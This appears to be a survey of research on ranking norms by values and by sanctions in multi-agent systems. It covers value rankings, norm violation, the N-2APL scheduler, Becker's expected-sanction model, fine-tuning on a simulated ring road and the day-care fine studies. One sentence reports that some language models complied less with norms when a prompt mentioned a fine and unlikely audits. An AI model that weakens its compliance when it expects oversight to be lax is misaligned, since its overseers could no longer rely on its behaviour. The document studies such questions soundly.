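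The full method limits this growth by including the cost of norms. Suppose the authority has a budget of 5 and weighs cost and value support equally. In the example, free crossing costs nothing and the form for locals costs 2. Free crossing alone gets an overall score of 0.67, and adding the form lowers it to 0.55, so the method leaves the form out. Costs can include political trouble as well as money. When Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues raise the cost of free crossing from 0 to 6, because unchecked passports might annoy neighbouring countries, the method no longer selects it. An authority could also use costs to record harm to a value, but it would then have to put a number on the harm, which the ranking was meant to avoid.

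The same score can rank individual norms, but not always sensibly. Suppose a driver ranks safety first, punctuality second and comfort third. "Check the brakes" supports safety and scores 4. "Take sunglasses" supports safety and comfort and scores 5. The sunglasses rank higher because the score depends on which values a norm supports, not how much it supports them. A designer could avoid this mistake with the numbers of Tielman and colleagues, for example by giving the brakes 50 for safety and the sunglasses 1.

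### Breaking a norm for the sake of its values

In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) use rankings of values to decide when an agent should break a norm. They argue that nobody can foresee every situation when writing a rule, so an agent in the real world must be able to go back to the values the rule serves. On their account, a rule's strength depends on the values it promotes and on how those values are ordered by an "audience", which is a ranking of values. An objection to an action defeats the argument for that action unless the argument rests on a value that the audience ranks above the one behind the objection.

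Their main example is the British rule that drivers must keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. A stationary obstacle blocks the driver's lane while another car approaches, and both cars can still stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations. Bench-Capon and Modgil mark the values that each combination harms:

- If the driver keeps left and continues or slows down, the car hits the obstacle, which harms the driver's progress and safety.
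- If the driver keeps left and stops, only progress suffers.
- If the driver changes lane and the other car stops, only the other car's progress suffers. If the other car continues or merely slows down, they collide head-on and both drivers lose progress and safety.
- If the driver mounts the pavement, pedestrians are in danger.

A driver who ranks safety above progress will stop and so obey the rule. If there is no other car, however, changing lane is safe, and stopping would sacrifice progress for no gain. The driver should then break the rule by changing lane rather than by using the pavement, which could still have pedestrians on it.

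The ranking of values has little effect on the driver's choice in this example. On the empty road, changing lane harms no value, so it is the best choice whether the driver ranks safety or progress first. On the busy road, much depends on how likely the other car is to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the driver could argue about what the other driver will do, or calculate an expected value. Elsewhere in the paper they doubt that quantitative calculations can settle realistic moral dilemmas, but they accept that a complete model may have to combine argument and calculation.

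Some numbers seem unavoidable here, because the labels show only whether an action promotes a value, harms it or does not affect it. A one-in-a-million risk of a crash gets the same label as a 50% risk. A driver who put safety first and counted every risk as a harm would never overtake a cyclist.

Their case against simply preventing or punishing violations is stronger. Bollards that keep vehicles out of a park protect the people in it, but they also block the ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. A fine leaves the ambulance driver a choice but makes the right one less attractive. In an earlier paper, *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil consider letting officials waive the penalty when a violation was justified. This works only if the officials agree, and Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that dissidents such as Gandhi and Mandela could not count on that.

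### Do safety and punctuality share a scale?

Adding a safety score to a punctuality score assumes that the two are commensurable, meaning that amounts of one can be exchanged for amounts of the other. To see how much depends on this, let one unit of safety be worth *k* units of punctuality. The totals for the sunglasses become:

- no special circumstances: *k* − 1
- bright sun: 3*k* − 1
- running late: *k* − 2
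- both: 3*k* − 2

The original table assumed that *k* is 1. The three norms about sun and lateness stay the same for any *k* between 2/3 and 2, so the designer needs only a rough estimate of the exchange rate. Ranking the norms takes slightly more precision, because forgetting the sunglasses in the sun is worse than taking them when late only if 3*k* − 1 > 2 − *k*, which means *k* > 3/4.

The permission is far more fragile because it holds only if *k* is exactly 1. At 1.01 the driver must take sunglasses on every ordinary day, and at 0.99 the driver must not take them. With numbers from real users, totals would almost never be exactly zero, so an app that followed the sign rule would hardly ever permit anything. It would be better to treat every total within some margin of zero as a permission.

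The 2019 paper also assumes that the numbers form a ratio scale, which has a true zero and lets one amount be meaningfully called twice another. The sign rule depends on that zero. If an app asks people to rate how good each action is for safety from 1 to 10, every rating is positive, so every helpful step becomes obligatory unless another value contributes negative scores.

These checks help someone who accepts an exchange rate between values but doesn't know it exactly, but they don't address the objection that no amount of punctuality could make up for a death. Tielman and colleagues leave open whether their method could work without commensurability, and say it needs only some way to compare how well actions promote values.

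They also point to an idea that softens the problem, which is to make a value less important once a person has enough of it. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, apply this to a robot that chooses meals for an elderly user. Each value *v* has a target *T*(*v*) and a current level *S*(*v*), which falls over time if nobody does anything for that value. A weight called salience, sal(*v*), reflects how relevant the value is to the task. The robot chooses the plan that leaves the smallest total of weighted, squared shortfalls:

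Σ sal(*v*) × (max{*T*(*v*) − *S*(*v*), 0})²

In their example the values are desire, health, wealth and sustainability, all with a target of 100 and equal salience. The current levels are 110, 50, 80 and 20. The table gives the effects of each meal and, with every salience set to 1, the resulting total:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
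| toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| pizza from a local firm | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal, for instance, falls short of its targets by 40 for health, 27 for wealth and 65 for sustainability. The squares of these shortfalls add up to 6,554, the lowest total, so the robot should serve this meal. Yet Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza. Either the reported choice or one of the published numbers must be wrong, so anyone who reuses the example should recalculate it.

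The error doesn't undermine the idea of a target. Because the formula squares the shortfall, gaining ten points of health lowers the total by 900 when health is at 50, by 100 when it is at 90, and not at all once it reaches 100. The strength of a norm about healthy food would therefore depend on what the user has eaten lately, which seems right. Bench-Capon and Modgil similarly distinguish values where more is always better from values, such as feasting, that people can have enough of.

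But the formula still adds shortfalls in health to shortfalls in wealth, so, like the simple sum, it needs a common scale. Targets also suit some values badly. If safety stood at 130 after a month of careful driving, the driver could lose 30 points without creating a shortfall, and the seat-belt norm would briefly have no strength.

### Umbrellas in the wind

When several circumstances apply at once, Tielman and colleagues add their adjustments together. This assumes that each circumstance has the same effect whatever the others are. Suppose strong wind makes an umbrella awkward to carry and takes 1 off John's health score. On a wet and windy day the total is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so the agent tells him to take the umbrella. But the wind will probably turn it inside out, so John will get wet while carrying something that hurts his back.

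The designer can add an adjustment for the pair, say −4 for rain and wind together, which brings the total down to −3. This requires collecting more numbers, because ten circumstances make 45 pairs, and each pair may need its own adjustment for every action and value. A sensible compromise is to start with adjustments for single circumstances and add one for a pair only when the agent gives bad advice.

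Somebody has to supply these numbers. Asking users about their habits won't reveal the numbers, because a habit results from all of a person's values together. Someone who never wears sunglasses may care little about safety, hate looking for things or live somewhere cloudy, and an app that guessed the wrong reason would give bad advice about everything else.

Value labels without numbers can be just as hard to settle. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss the fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who sings all summer and begs for food in winter. If refusing promotes only the ant's pleasure, the ant should put the grasshopper's life first and share the food. If refusing promotes justice, because the grasshopper knew that winter was coming, the ant can defensibly refuse. And if the ant enjoyed the singing, justice may require the ant to give the grasshopper food in return. The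 same act is labelled with different values in each case, so the choice of labels can affect the decision as much as the ranking of values does.

### Do people's values predict their choices?

Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, tested a value-based method on people. They had built a phone app that lets family members make commitments about sharing their locations. A father and daughter might agree that the app will share her location with him when she is at the park, but not between three and five o'clock. If she is at the park at four, the app has to break one of the commitments.

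To predict which one a user would rather keep, Kayal and colleagues use value profiles. A profile divides a total of 1 among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. Each user has a general profile, *g*, and each commitment has a profile that shows how it supports the five values. For two conflicting commitments with profiles *c*₁ and *c*₂, the model calculates for each value

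|*c*₂ − *g*| − |*c*₁ − *g*|

A positive result favours the first commitment, because its profile is closer to the user's. If a user gives safety 0.5 and the two commitments give it 0.6 and 0.2, they differ from the user by 0.1 and 0.3, so the result for safety is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A statistical model then combines the five results into a prediction.

The study had 396 participants, whom Kayal and colleagues recruited online and paid $1 each. Every participant played either a parent or an eight-year-old child in eight short scenarios, wrote a commitment to solve the problem in each, and divided up a pie chart to show how it supported the five values. The scenarios came in pairs that should have produced conflicting commitments. When they did, the participant used a slider to show which one to keep. This produced 1,067 conflicts, and the participants usually had a clear preference. They favoured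 the newer commitment 65.5% of the time, so every version of the prediction model took the order into account:

| Information in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| order only | 68.4% |
| order and values, with the participant's own ratings of the commitments | 72.3% |
| order and values, with average ratings of the commitments | 74.4% |
| order and whether each commitment required or forbade sharing | 77.6% |
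| all of the above | 77.9% |

Kayal and colleagues conclude that values significantly improve prediction, which is true in comparison with order alone. But once the model includes the type of norm, adding values improves prediction by only 0.3 percentage points, or about three conflicts in the whole study. Values and norm type probably provide overlapping information, since a commitment to share a child's location usually serves safety. Consistent with this, the effect of the average safety ratings halved when norm type was added to the model. A designer who only wanted to predict users' preferences could leave out the pie charts and use which commitment is newer and which one requires sharing.

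The way the model compares profiles may have limited how much the values helped. It scores a commitment by how closely it resembles the user's profile instead of by how much it promotes what the user cares about. If a user gives safety 0.5, a commitment that gives it 0.9 is as far away as one that gives it 0.1. Because every profile adds up to 1, a commitment that might save a child's life can have the same profile as one that makes the child very slightly safer. The totals of Tielman and colleagues keep this difference until the sign rule discards it, but this study didn't test them.

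Kayal and colleagues found that average ratings of the commitments predicted choices better than the participants' own ratings did, so an app may not need to question every user about every norm. They also report very high agreement about how each commitment affected the five values, with a reliability coefficient (Cronbach's alpha) between 0.91 and 0.99. This coefficient rises with the number of raters, and with a hundred raters it can exceed 0.9 even if the ratings of any two people correlate at only 0.1. A high coefficient therefore shows that the averages are stable, but individuals may still disagree a lot.

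General profiles were less reliable. Participants gave theirs at the beginning and at the end, and the coefficient ranged from 0.52 for privacy to 0.75 for friendship. If people's stated concern for privacy shifts within one session, an app shouldn't treat a single answer as permanent.

### Whose values count

In the study by Kayal and colleagues, the same participant wrote both of the conflicting commitments, a deliberate simplification that left out the hardest conflicts in a family. A parent who wants to know where a child is and a child who wants to be left alone can each have a consistent value profile, so comparing their commitments against one profile leaves open whose profile the app should use.

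The other methods also assume that somebody has settled this question. Tielman and colleagues derive norms from the values of a single user, and describe the results as close to personal preferences about the user's own behaviour. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues begin with society's ranking of values and don't explain how to obtain it. Voting won't always produce such a ranking. Suppose one family member ranks safety above privacy above independence, a second ranks privacy above independence above safety, and a third ranks independence above safety above privacy. Two of the three then prefer safety to privacy, two prefer privacy to independence, and two prefer independence to safety, so the majority has no consistent ranking.

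Bench-Capon and Modgil would take a ranking of values from court decisions, because judges often reveal one when they decide a hard case. They also suggest fables and parables, which were written to recommend particular rankings. They prefer these sources to statistical learning from large sets of cases, which finds the usual rule but is poor at finding the exceptions that justify breaking it. But court decisions shift as social values change, and stories can recommend conflicting rankings. In the fable, the ant is right to refuse to share, while the father in the parable of the prodigal son welcomes a spendthrift home and feeds him. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that several rankings may be morally acceptable, and note that giving every agent the same one would impose the designer's view of morality on everybody.

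Where several parties have a stake in the norms, they can bargain instead. Kafali, Arslan and colleagues model the writing of norms as a negotiation between agents that represent different values, such as patient safety, privacy and national security, and look for a set of norms that every agent can accept. This avoids the need for a common ranking, but the compromise may be unfair, since a party that badly needs an agreement may accept poor terms. For example, a family app that simply let its members bargain would probably favour the parents, who pay for the phone. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, argue that choosing safety over a person's autonomy, or accuracy over fairness, often takes moral judgement that people can defend on ethical grounds.

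## Ranking norms by the sanctions for breaking them

People who can't agree on how to rank values can often still agree on a list of fines. An authority sets the penalties, and each agent can rank the norms by how much it wants to avoid the penalty for breaking each one, without knowing what the norms are for.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, built this idea into N-2APL, a programming language in which a designer describes an agent by its beliefs, goals and plans. An organisation outside the agent watches what agents do, tells each one which norms apply to it, and punishes violations. An obligation has four parts:

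⟨*c*, O(*ι*, *o*), *d*, *s*⟩

If condition *c* holds, agent *ι* must bring about *o* before deadline *d*, or the organisation will impose sanction *s*. For example, once a conference has assigned a paper to a reviewer, the reviewer must return the review before the notification phase starts, or the conference will blacklist the reviewer.

A prohibition has the same four parts, with F for "forbidden" in place of O, but its sanction applies every time the prohibition is broken, whereas missing an obligation's deadline brings only one sanction. For example, a conference that bans papers longer than eight pages can reject every overlong paper an author submits.

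### Which review to write

The programmer gives each N-2APL agent a single ranking of its goals and the sanctions it might face. An obligation has the same priority as its sanction, so an agent obliged to review a paper does so only to avoid being blacklisted. A "social" agent ranks every obligation above its own goals, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse.

The ranking orders sanctions by severity but doesn't show how much worse one is than another. Submitting a review late to a major conference is worse than submitting one late to an informal workshop, but the agent can't tell whether it is as bad as submitting two late workshop reviews. N-2APL avoids this question by letting a higher-ranked sanction outweigh any number of lower-ranked ones.

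The agent also has to fit its plans into the time available. Every plan has a fixed duration, which the agent knows in advance, and many have a deadline. Some plans, such as reviewing a paper, take the agent's undivided attention, so it can carry out only one of them at a time. Alechina and colleagues call these plans atomic. Other plans can run alongside them, as when the reviewer eats a sandwich on the train while reading. The agent builds its schedule as follows:

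1. Sort the plans by priority, highest first.
2. Take the next plan, and drop it if it would break a prohibition with a higher priority than its own.
3. If the plan isn't atomic, keep it as long as it can finish by its deadline.
4. If the plan is atomic, insert it among the atomic plans already in the schedule, in order of deadline. Keep it only if every plan in the new sequence still finishes on time.
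5. Go back to step 2 until no plans are left.

Suppose it is one o'clock and three reviews are due at five. The review for the major conference takes three hours, and the two workshop reviews take two hours each. The agent considers the major review first and schedules it from one until four. A workshop review would then finish at six, so the agent drops both. It delivers one review with an hour to spare. It could have delivered both workshop reviews by five, but it accepts the two small sanctions for missing them to avoid the large one for missing the major review.

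Priority determines which plans stay in the schedule, but not their order. Suppose the agent also has to write a short review for another workshop by two, and writing it takes an hour. This review has a low priority but the earliest deadline, so the agent writes it first, starts the major review at two, and finishes both on time.

An N-2APL agent abandons a plan as soon as it can no longer meet the deadline, because the sanction has become unavoidable. This makes sense for the agent but can defeat the purpose of the norm. A review that arrives an hour late might still be useful to the conference, but the agent no longer has any reason to write it. The organisation could solve this with a second obligation that begins when the first deadline passes and has its own sanction.

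### Good schedules and optimal ones

In the review example the agent found the best schedule for its ranking, but N-2APL doesn't always do so. Alechina and colleagues call a set of plans optimal if the agent can finish them all on time and no other such set is better. "Better" means a higher total priority if priorities are numbers, or more of the high-priority plans if they are only an order. Finding an optimal set is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of plans grows. With numerical priorities and one shared deadline, it is the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items.

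N-2APL therefore aims for a weaker standard, which Alechina and colleagues call preference-maximal. The agent needs an excuse for each plan it leaves out, and there are three acceptable ones:

- the plan couldn't meet its deadline even on its own;
- it clashes with plans in the schedule that all have the same or a higher priority;
- it breaks a prohibition with the same or a higher priority.

They prove that the algorithm always produces a set that meets this standard, in time that grows with the square of the number of plans. However, the standard requires a justification only for the plans the agent leaves out, so read literally it would allow a schedule containing a plan that breaks a very serious prohibition. The algorithm drops such plans in step 2, so a programmer who wants to exclude them should implement the algorithm rather than the standard.

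The weaker standard can lead the agent to miss more deadlines than necessary when priorities are equal. Suppose all three reviews due at five have the same priority and the agent considers the three-hour one first. It keeps that review and drops the other two, with a valid excuse for both because each clashes with a plan of equal priority. But it misses two deadlines when it could have missed only one. Considering the shortest plan first among those of equal priority would fix this example, but not every case.

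The exact problem is manageable for an agent with few plans. Ten plans form only 1,024 sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. The quadratic algorithm becomes useful when an agent has hundreds of plans or has to reschedule many times a second.

Four further theorems concern restrictions that N-2APL places on programs. If a designer lifts any of them, the agent either can't plan quickly or may fail to find a preference-maximal schedule:

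- prohibitions can't have deadlines;
- an atomic plan can't be a step in a larger plan;
- atomic plans must be able to run alongside the others;
- actions in the outside world must be able to run in parallel.

The ban on deadlines for prohibitions is the most awkward of these, because many prohibitions are temporary. If the neighbours forbid drilling before nine in the morning, a sensible agent would consider waiting until nine. It would then have to schedule jobs with earliest starting times as well as deadlines, which is a much harder problem. N-2APL instead treats the prohibition as permanent, so an agent that ranks it above putting up a shelf will never drill.

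### The chance of getting caught

An N-2APL agent assumes that every violation brings its sanction, but real enforcers miss a lot. The economist Gary Becker, in an essay from 1968 that he reprinted in a later collection (Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*), treated breaking the law as a decision like any other, in which people weigh what they gain against what they risk. In the simplest version, an agent that gains *g* from a violation and faces a fine *f* with probability *p* should commit the violation if

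*g* > *p* × *f*

The right-hand side is the expected sanction. Suppose a train ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and an inspector checks one journey in thirty. The expected sanction is €2, so a passenger who cares only about money won't buy a ticket. Doubling the fine or the number of inspections raises the expected sanction to €4, and buying the ticket becomes the better choice.

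The chance of detection can reverse a ranking of norms. A norm with a fine of 100 and a 5% chance of detection has an expected sanction of 5. One with a fine of 20 and a 50% chance has an expected sanction of 10, so it is twice as strong in practice. An N-2APL agent that ranked the two by their fines would put the wrong one first. It couldn't correct the mistake from the ranking alone, because a ranking doesn't include the amounts needed to calculate expected sanctions.

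Some agents do this calculation themselves. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework by Fagundes and colleagues in which an agent chooses between complying and violating by expected utility, which includes the loss from the sanction and the probability of detection. A norm then becomes weaker when detection is less likely, even though what it protects matters just as much.

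An authority could also save money by hiring fewer inspectors and raising the fine enough to keep the expected sanction the same. But according to Becker, people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a harsher punishment. Halving inspections and doubling the fine may therefore lead these agents to commit more violations.

### Tuning fines on a ring road

A system's designer has to decide how large each fine should be. In an earlier paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues revised the sanction for one norm while the system was running. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, extends the method to several norms at once. Their example is a circular two-lane road. The city council wants cars to complete the loop quickly and few of them to stop. It has two norms, a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars,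 each with its own fine.

Every driver has preferences about speed and distance, and a maximum amount they will pay to violate each norm. The simulation has four types of driver. "BraveRich" drivers want to drive fast and close to the car in front, and will pay up to 2 for each violation. "BraveMiddleClass" drivers want the same but will pay only up to 1. "BravePoor" and "Cautious" drivers won't pay anything. With no fine, all four types have a reason to violate the norms, though Cautious drivers prefer to go slowly when neither choice costs them anything.

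From these limits the designer can calculate the largest share of drivers who might violate a norm at each fine:

| Fine | Equal numbers of each type | 75% Cautious | 75% BraveRich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A fine of 2 almost eliminates speeding in one population and hardly affects it in another. The designer therefore can't judge how strong the norms are from a list of fines without knowing who has to pay them. The percentages are upper limits, since heavy traffic can stop even a BraveRich driver from speeding.

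A fine of 3 for both norms would make everybody comply, but Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a norm can be useless or even harmful when everybody obeys it. Their system therefore learns from observation how obedience affects the council's goals. It stores what it learns in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each arrow marks an influence and each variable has a table of probabilities. Arrows run from the traffic conditions (the number of cars and whether an obstacle blocks a lane) to the norms and the goals, and from the norms to the goals.

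Here is an invented example with one set of traffic conditions. The table gives the chance of meeting the council's goals for each combination of behaviour:

| | Drivers keep their distance | Drivers follow too closely |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers obey the speed limit | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Drivers speed | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Suppose that drivers speed half the time and follow too closely 80% of the time. The overall chance of meeting the goals is then 0.70, and the council wants at least 0.80. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose six strategies for deciding which violations to encourage or discourage:

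- *Naive synergy* considers each norm separately and takes current behaviour on the other norm as given. Obeying the speed limit gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, and speeding gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. The strategy recommends more speeding.
- *Combined synergy* picks the best cell in the table, 0.9, and recommends fewer violations of both norms.
- *Naive sensitivity analysis* calculates how far the violation rate of each norm would have to change by itself to reach the target.
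- *n-CPT sensitivity analysis* calculates the changes to all the norms together.
- *Synergy+MLE* starts from combined synergy and adds the most likely explanation for a failure, such as drivers following too closely.
- *State-based* also considers how well drivers obey the norms overall, and revises only one kind of norm at a time.

The example shows why it can matter whether a strategy considers the norms together. If every car sped, the chance of meeting the goals would rise only to 0.74, and changing the distance rate alone would leave it at 0.70. No change to a single norm can raise the chance to 0.80, but full obedience to both would raise it to 0.90.

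After a strategy recommends a behaviour, the system looks for the closest untried combination of fines that should produce it. It tries these fines on the road, measures the result, and repeats the process if the goals are still not met.

### How quickly the fines improve

Dell'Anna and colleagues ran twelve experiments, combining three populations of drivers with four versions of the two norms. Each fine could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and could differ between two sets of traffic conditions, which gives 256 possible configurations. In the easiest experiment 96 of these met the target, and in the hardest only 3 did. The table shows the average number of revisions each strategy needed in four of the experiments. The last row is calculated for a random search that never repeats a configuration.

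| Strategy | 96 of 256 succeed | 6 of 256 | 4 of 256 | 3 of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive synergy | 1.4 | 5.5 | 33.4 | 20.6 |
| Combined synergy | 1.4 | 9.1 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| Naive sensitivity | 1.4 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 52.3 |
| n-CPT sensitivity | 1.4 | 12.4 | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| Synergy+MLE | 1.2 | 7.1 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| State-based | 1.1 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 32.8 |
| Random search | 1.6 | 35.7 | 50.4 | 63.3 |

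Dell'Anna and colleagues claim a much larger advantage, writing that a random strategy would explore 62.5% of the configurations in the easiest experiment and 98.8% in the hardest. But these are the shares of configurations that fail. A random search would on average find a successful one after trying about 1% of the configurations in the easiest experiment and 25% in the hardest.

In the corrected comparison, n-CPT sensitivity analysis still does better than random search when good configurations are rare. In the hardest experiment, it needed about a fifth as many revisions. It wasn't reliable in every run, though, and one run took 162 revisions. When good configurations are common, the choice of strategy hardly matters, and in two of the easier experiments n-CPT needed slightly more revisions than random search would.

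The simulation also gives the system advantages that a real council wouldn't have. The system detects violations perfectly and has exact data on what each type of driver will pay, and the drivers' preferences never change. Even so, it can set fines too high. In one illustration, 30% of drivers violate a norm that carries no fine, and the goals require a rate of about 10%. A fine of 2 would achieve this, but the upper limit on violations stays above 30% until the fine reaches 4. The system therefore raises the fine straight to 4 and needs more revisions to lower it.

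The size of an effective fine is also a poor guide to how much the norm matters. Hardly any driver would go the wrong way round a ring road even without a fine, so the council may not need one, though a single violation could kill somebody. A minor norm that people are constantly tempted to break may need a large fine. Ranking these two norms by the fines needed to enforce them would place the minor one higher.

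Dell'Anna and colleagues define a better measure for this purpose, the importance of a norm, which is how much the chance of meeting the goals changes when violations of the norm become more or less common. They suggest using it to choose which norms to revise first. A norm's importance can also vary. In the invented example, the distance norm has an importance of 0 when half the drivers speed and 0.3 when none do.

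### When a fine becomes a price

All the drivers in this model respond to a higher fine by violating the norm less or by carrying on as before. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, found that people can respond to a fine by violating a norm more. They studied parents who collected their children late from day care, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the same title. Six centres introduced a fine and four served as a control group.

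For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. The six centres then fined parents about $3 for being more than ten minutes late, and abolished the fine after twelve weeks. Lateness rose significantly when the fine began and did not fall when it ended.

One explanation is that the fine turned a duty into a service that parents could buy. Suppose an extra half-hour at work is worth $4 to a parent, who would pay $5 to avoid the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting. The parent arrives on time. If a $3 fine replaces the guilt, the parent stays at work, because the half-hour is worth more than the fine. If the guilt doesn't return when the centre drops the fine, being late costs the parent nothing. A $10 fine would have made the parent arrive on time, but only while the centre kept charging it.

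Gneezy and Rustichini also argue that a penalty can change what people know. The agreement between parents and a day-care centre rarely specifies what happens to a parent who is late every week. A parent might fear an angry teacher or the loss of the child's place. Once the centre announces a fine of $3, the parent may conclude that nothing worse will happen, and would still believe this after the centre abolished the fine. A similar effect may explain why some of the language models that Okamoto and colleagues tested complied less when the prompt mentioned a fine and unlikely audits.

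A French town had the opposite experience, which Deschamps and Pénin (2014) describe in *La construction d'une sanction*. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine parents who came late to its 32 after-school centres. The average number of late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, a drop of almost 40%. Deschamps and Pénin attribute the success to three differences from Haifa:

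- the town consulted parents and others before introducing the fine;
- it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff, not by its financial cost;
- the fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

The town introduced all three together, so the figures can't show which of them mattered. The threat of exclusion may have had more effect than the money. Lateness was also rare to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups.

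A third study casts some doubt on how general the Haifa result is. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness participants expected of themselves, and their moral view of lateness did not shift as Gneezy and Rustichini had proposed. People who imagine a fine may behave differently from parents who have to leave a meeting, so the survey doesn't refute the field study. Together, the three studies suggest that a small flat fine can backfire but often won't. A designer who adds a fine to a norm people already respect should therefore measure compliance before and after.

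### Violations worth paying for

A norm has not always failed when people choose to break it and accept the sanction. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury, 2019) explains Becker's view that both crime and fighting it impose costs on society. The total loss is therefore usually lowest when some crime remains.

The same reasoning applies to day care. If a late pick-up costs the teacher the equivalent of $10 and staying at work is worth $50 to the parent, both can be better off when the parent stays late and the teacher gets $20. A fine that equals the harm discourages only the violations that do more harm than good. If the enforcer detects only some violations, the fine has to be larger to have the same effect:

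*f* = *h* / *p*

Here *h* is the harm and *p* is the chance of detection. A violation that does 10 units of harm and has a 25% chance of detection calls for a fine of 40. When a designer sets fines this way, ranking norms by expected sanction gives the same order as ranking them by loss.

Estimating the harm can be difficult. Asnières-sur-Seine put the cost of lateness at €9,000 for 2012, or about €5 for each late pick-up. Deschamps and Pénin think this leaves out more serious harms. Staff who feel that parents don't respect them may lose their motivation, and parents who see others come late without consequences may start coming late too. A €5 fine would have covered the overtime but neither of these harms.

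Rich agents create another problem. On the ring road, a fine of 2 leaves only the BraveRich drivers with a reason to speed. This would be efficient if they had the most urgent journeys, but they may just have the most money. A poor driver going to hospital would have to keep to the limit while a rich one going to lunch could speed. Fines that rise with income, as in Asnières-sur-Seine, reduce this unfairness. A designer of software agents can give them all the same budget, so that the amount an agent will pay reflects how badly it needs to break the norm.

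The method of charging can also make a fine work more like a fee for permission to break the norm. In the ring-road simulation, a driver who has paid a fine for breaking a norm can't receive another for the same norm until completing the loop, so after one speeding fine, the driver can speed for the rest of the loop at no extra charge. A council that wanted to discourage every act of speeding would have to charge for each one.

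Letting agents break a norm for a fee only makes sense when money or something else can make up for the harm. Money can pay a day-care teacher for an extra half-hour, but it can't compensate a child killed by a careless driver. Before choosing a fine, a designer should decide whether agents ought to obey the norm or just pay for the damage they do. N-2APL can't express this difference, because an agent sees only a sanction and its place in the ranking.

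### Agents that decide whether to punish

In N-2APL, the sanction is part of the norm, so missing a review deadline brings the same punishment whatever the reason. Yan and colleagues separate sanctions from norms in NPL(s), a language for writing norms that lets an agent decide whether and how to punish another. A norm in NPL(s) can name one or more sanction rules, each with its own conditions. These rules can apply to obedience as well as violations, so a designer can also use them for rewards.

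In their example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, a sanction rule checks whether she is in an emergency and creates a fine of 20 only if she isn't. A second norm then obliges another agent, Bob, to collect the fine multiplied by a factor (10 in this case) within two seconds, so Alice owes 200. If Bob doesn't collect it, a further rule removes him from the system.

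The emergency condition handles a problem that Bench-Capon and Modgil left to sympathetic officials, at least for the emergencies the designer foresaw. But it makes norms harder to rank in advance. Breaking Alice's norm carries a fine of 200 on an ordinary day and nothing in an emergency, so she has to work out which conditions apply before she can compare it with her other obligations. She also has to guess whether Bob will do his job.

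Bob faces removal if he fails to collect a fine, while Alice faces only the fine if she fails at the task itself. Ranking by sanctions therefore places Bob's duty to punish above Alice's duty to do the task, which is odd because the punishment is meant to protect Alice's duty. The harsher sanction may be necessary to keep enforcers honest, but an agent shouldn't conclude that collecting fines is the most important thing in the system. Bob's punishment also needs an enforcer, and Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can remove him automatically.

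They apply the language to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and other liquids. Each valve has an agent that controls it and estimates how fast the liquid flows, and another agent supervises the filling station. If a valve agent's record becomes too poor, the supervisor tells it to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, the supervisor makes it start a self-cleaning procedure. After five, the agent that runs the plant stops sending orders to the station and asks for a human to repair it.

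The implementation omits two parts of the enforcement model it draws on, one that checks whether past sanctions worked and one that revises the norms and sanctions in response. Yan and colleagues report no measurements of the plant's performance, so it is unclear whether the plant fills bottles more accurately with these sanctions than it would with a fixed maintenance schedule.

### Fines for forgetting

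People can break norms without choosing to, though most theories of sanctions assume that they choose. Someone who forgets the car keys doesn't weigh forgetting against a fine. A penalty can still help, but only by giving the person a reason to take precautions, such as hanging the keys by the door.

Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of forgetting from *q*₀ to *q*₁. With a fine *f* and a chance of detection *p*, the precaution is worth taking if

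(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *p* × *f* > *c*

A parent loses track of time on 10% of days, and setting an alarm would reduce this to 2%. The parent would pay 50 cents a day to avoid the nuisance of the alarm, and the day-care centre notices every late arrival. With a fine of $3, the alarm saves an average of 24 cents a day in fines, so the parent doesn't set it. With a fine of $10, it saves 80 cents a day, so the parent does. If no precaution would help, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are equal, and even an enormous fine won't prevent any forgetting.

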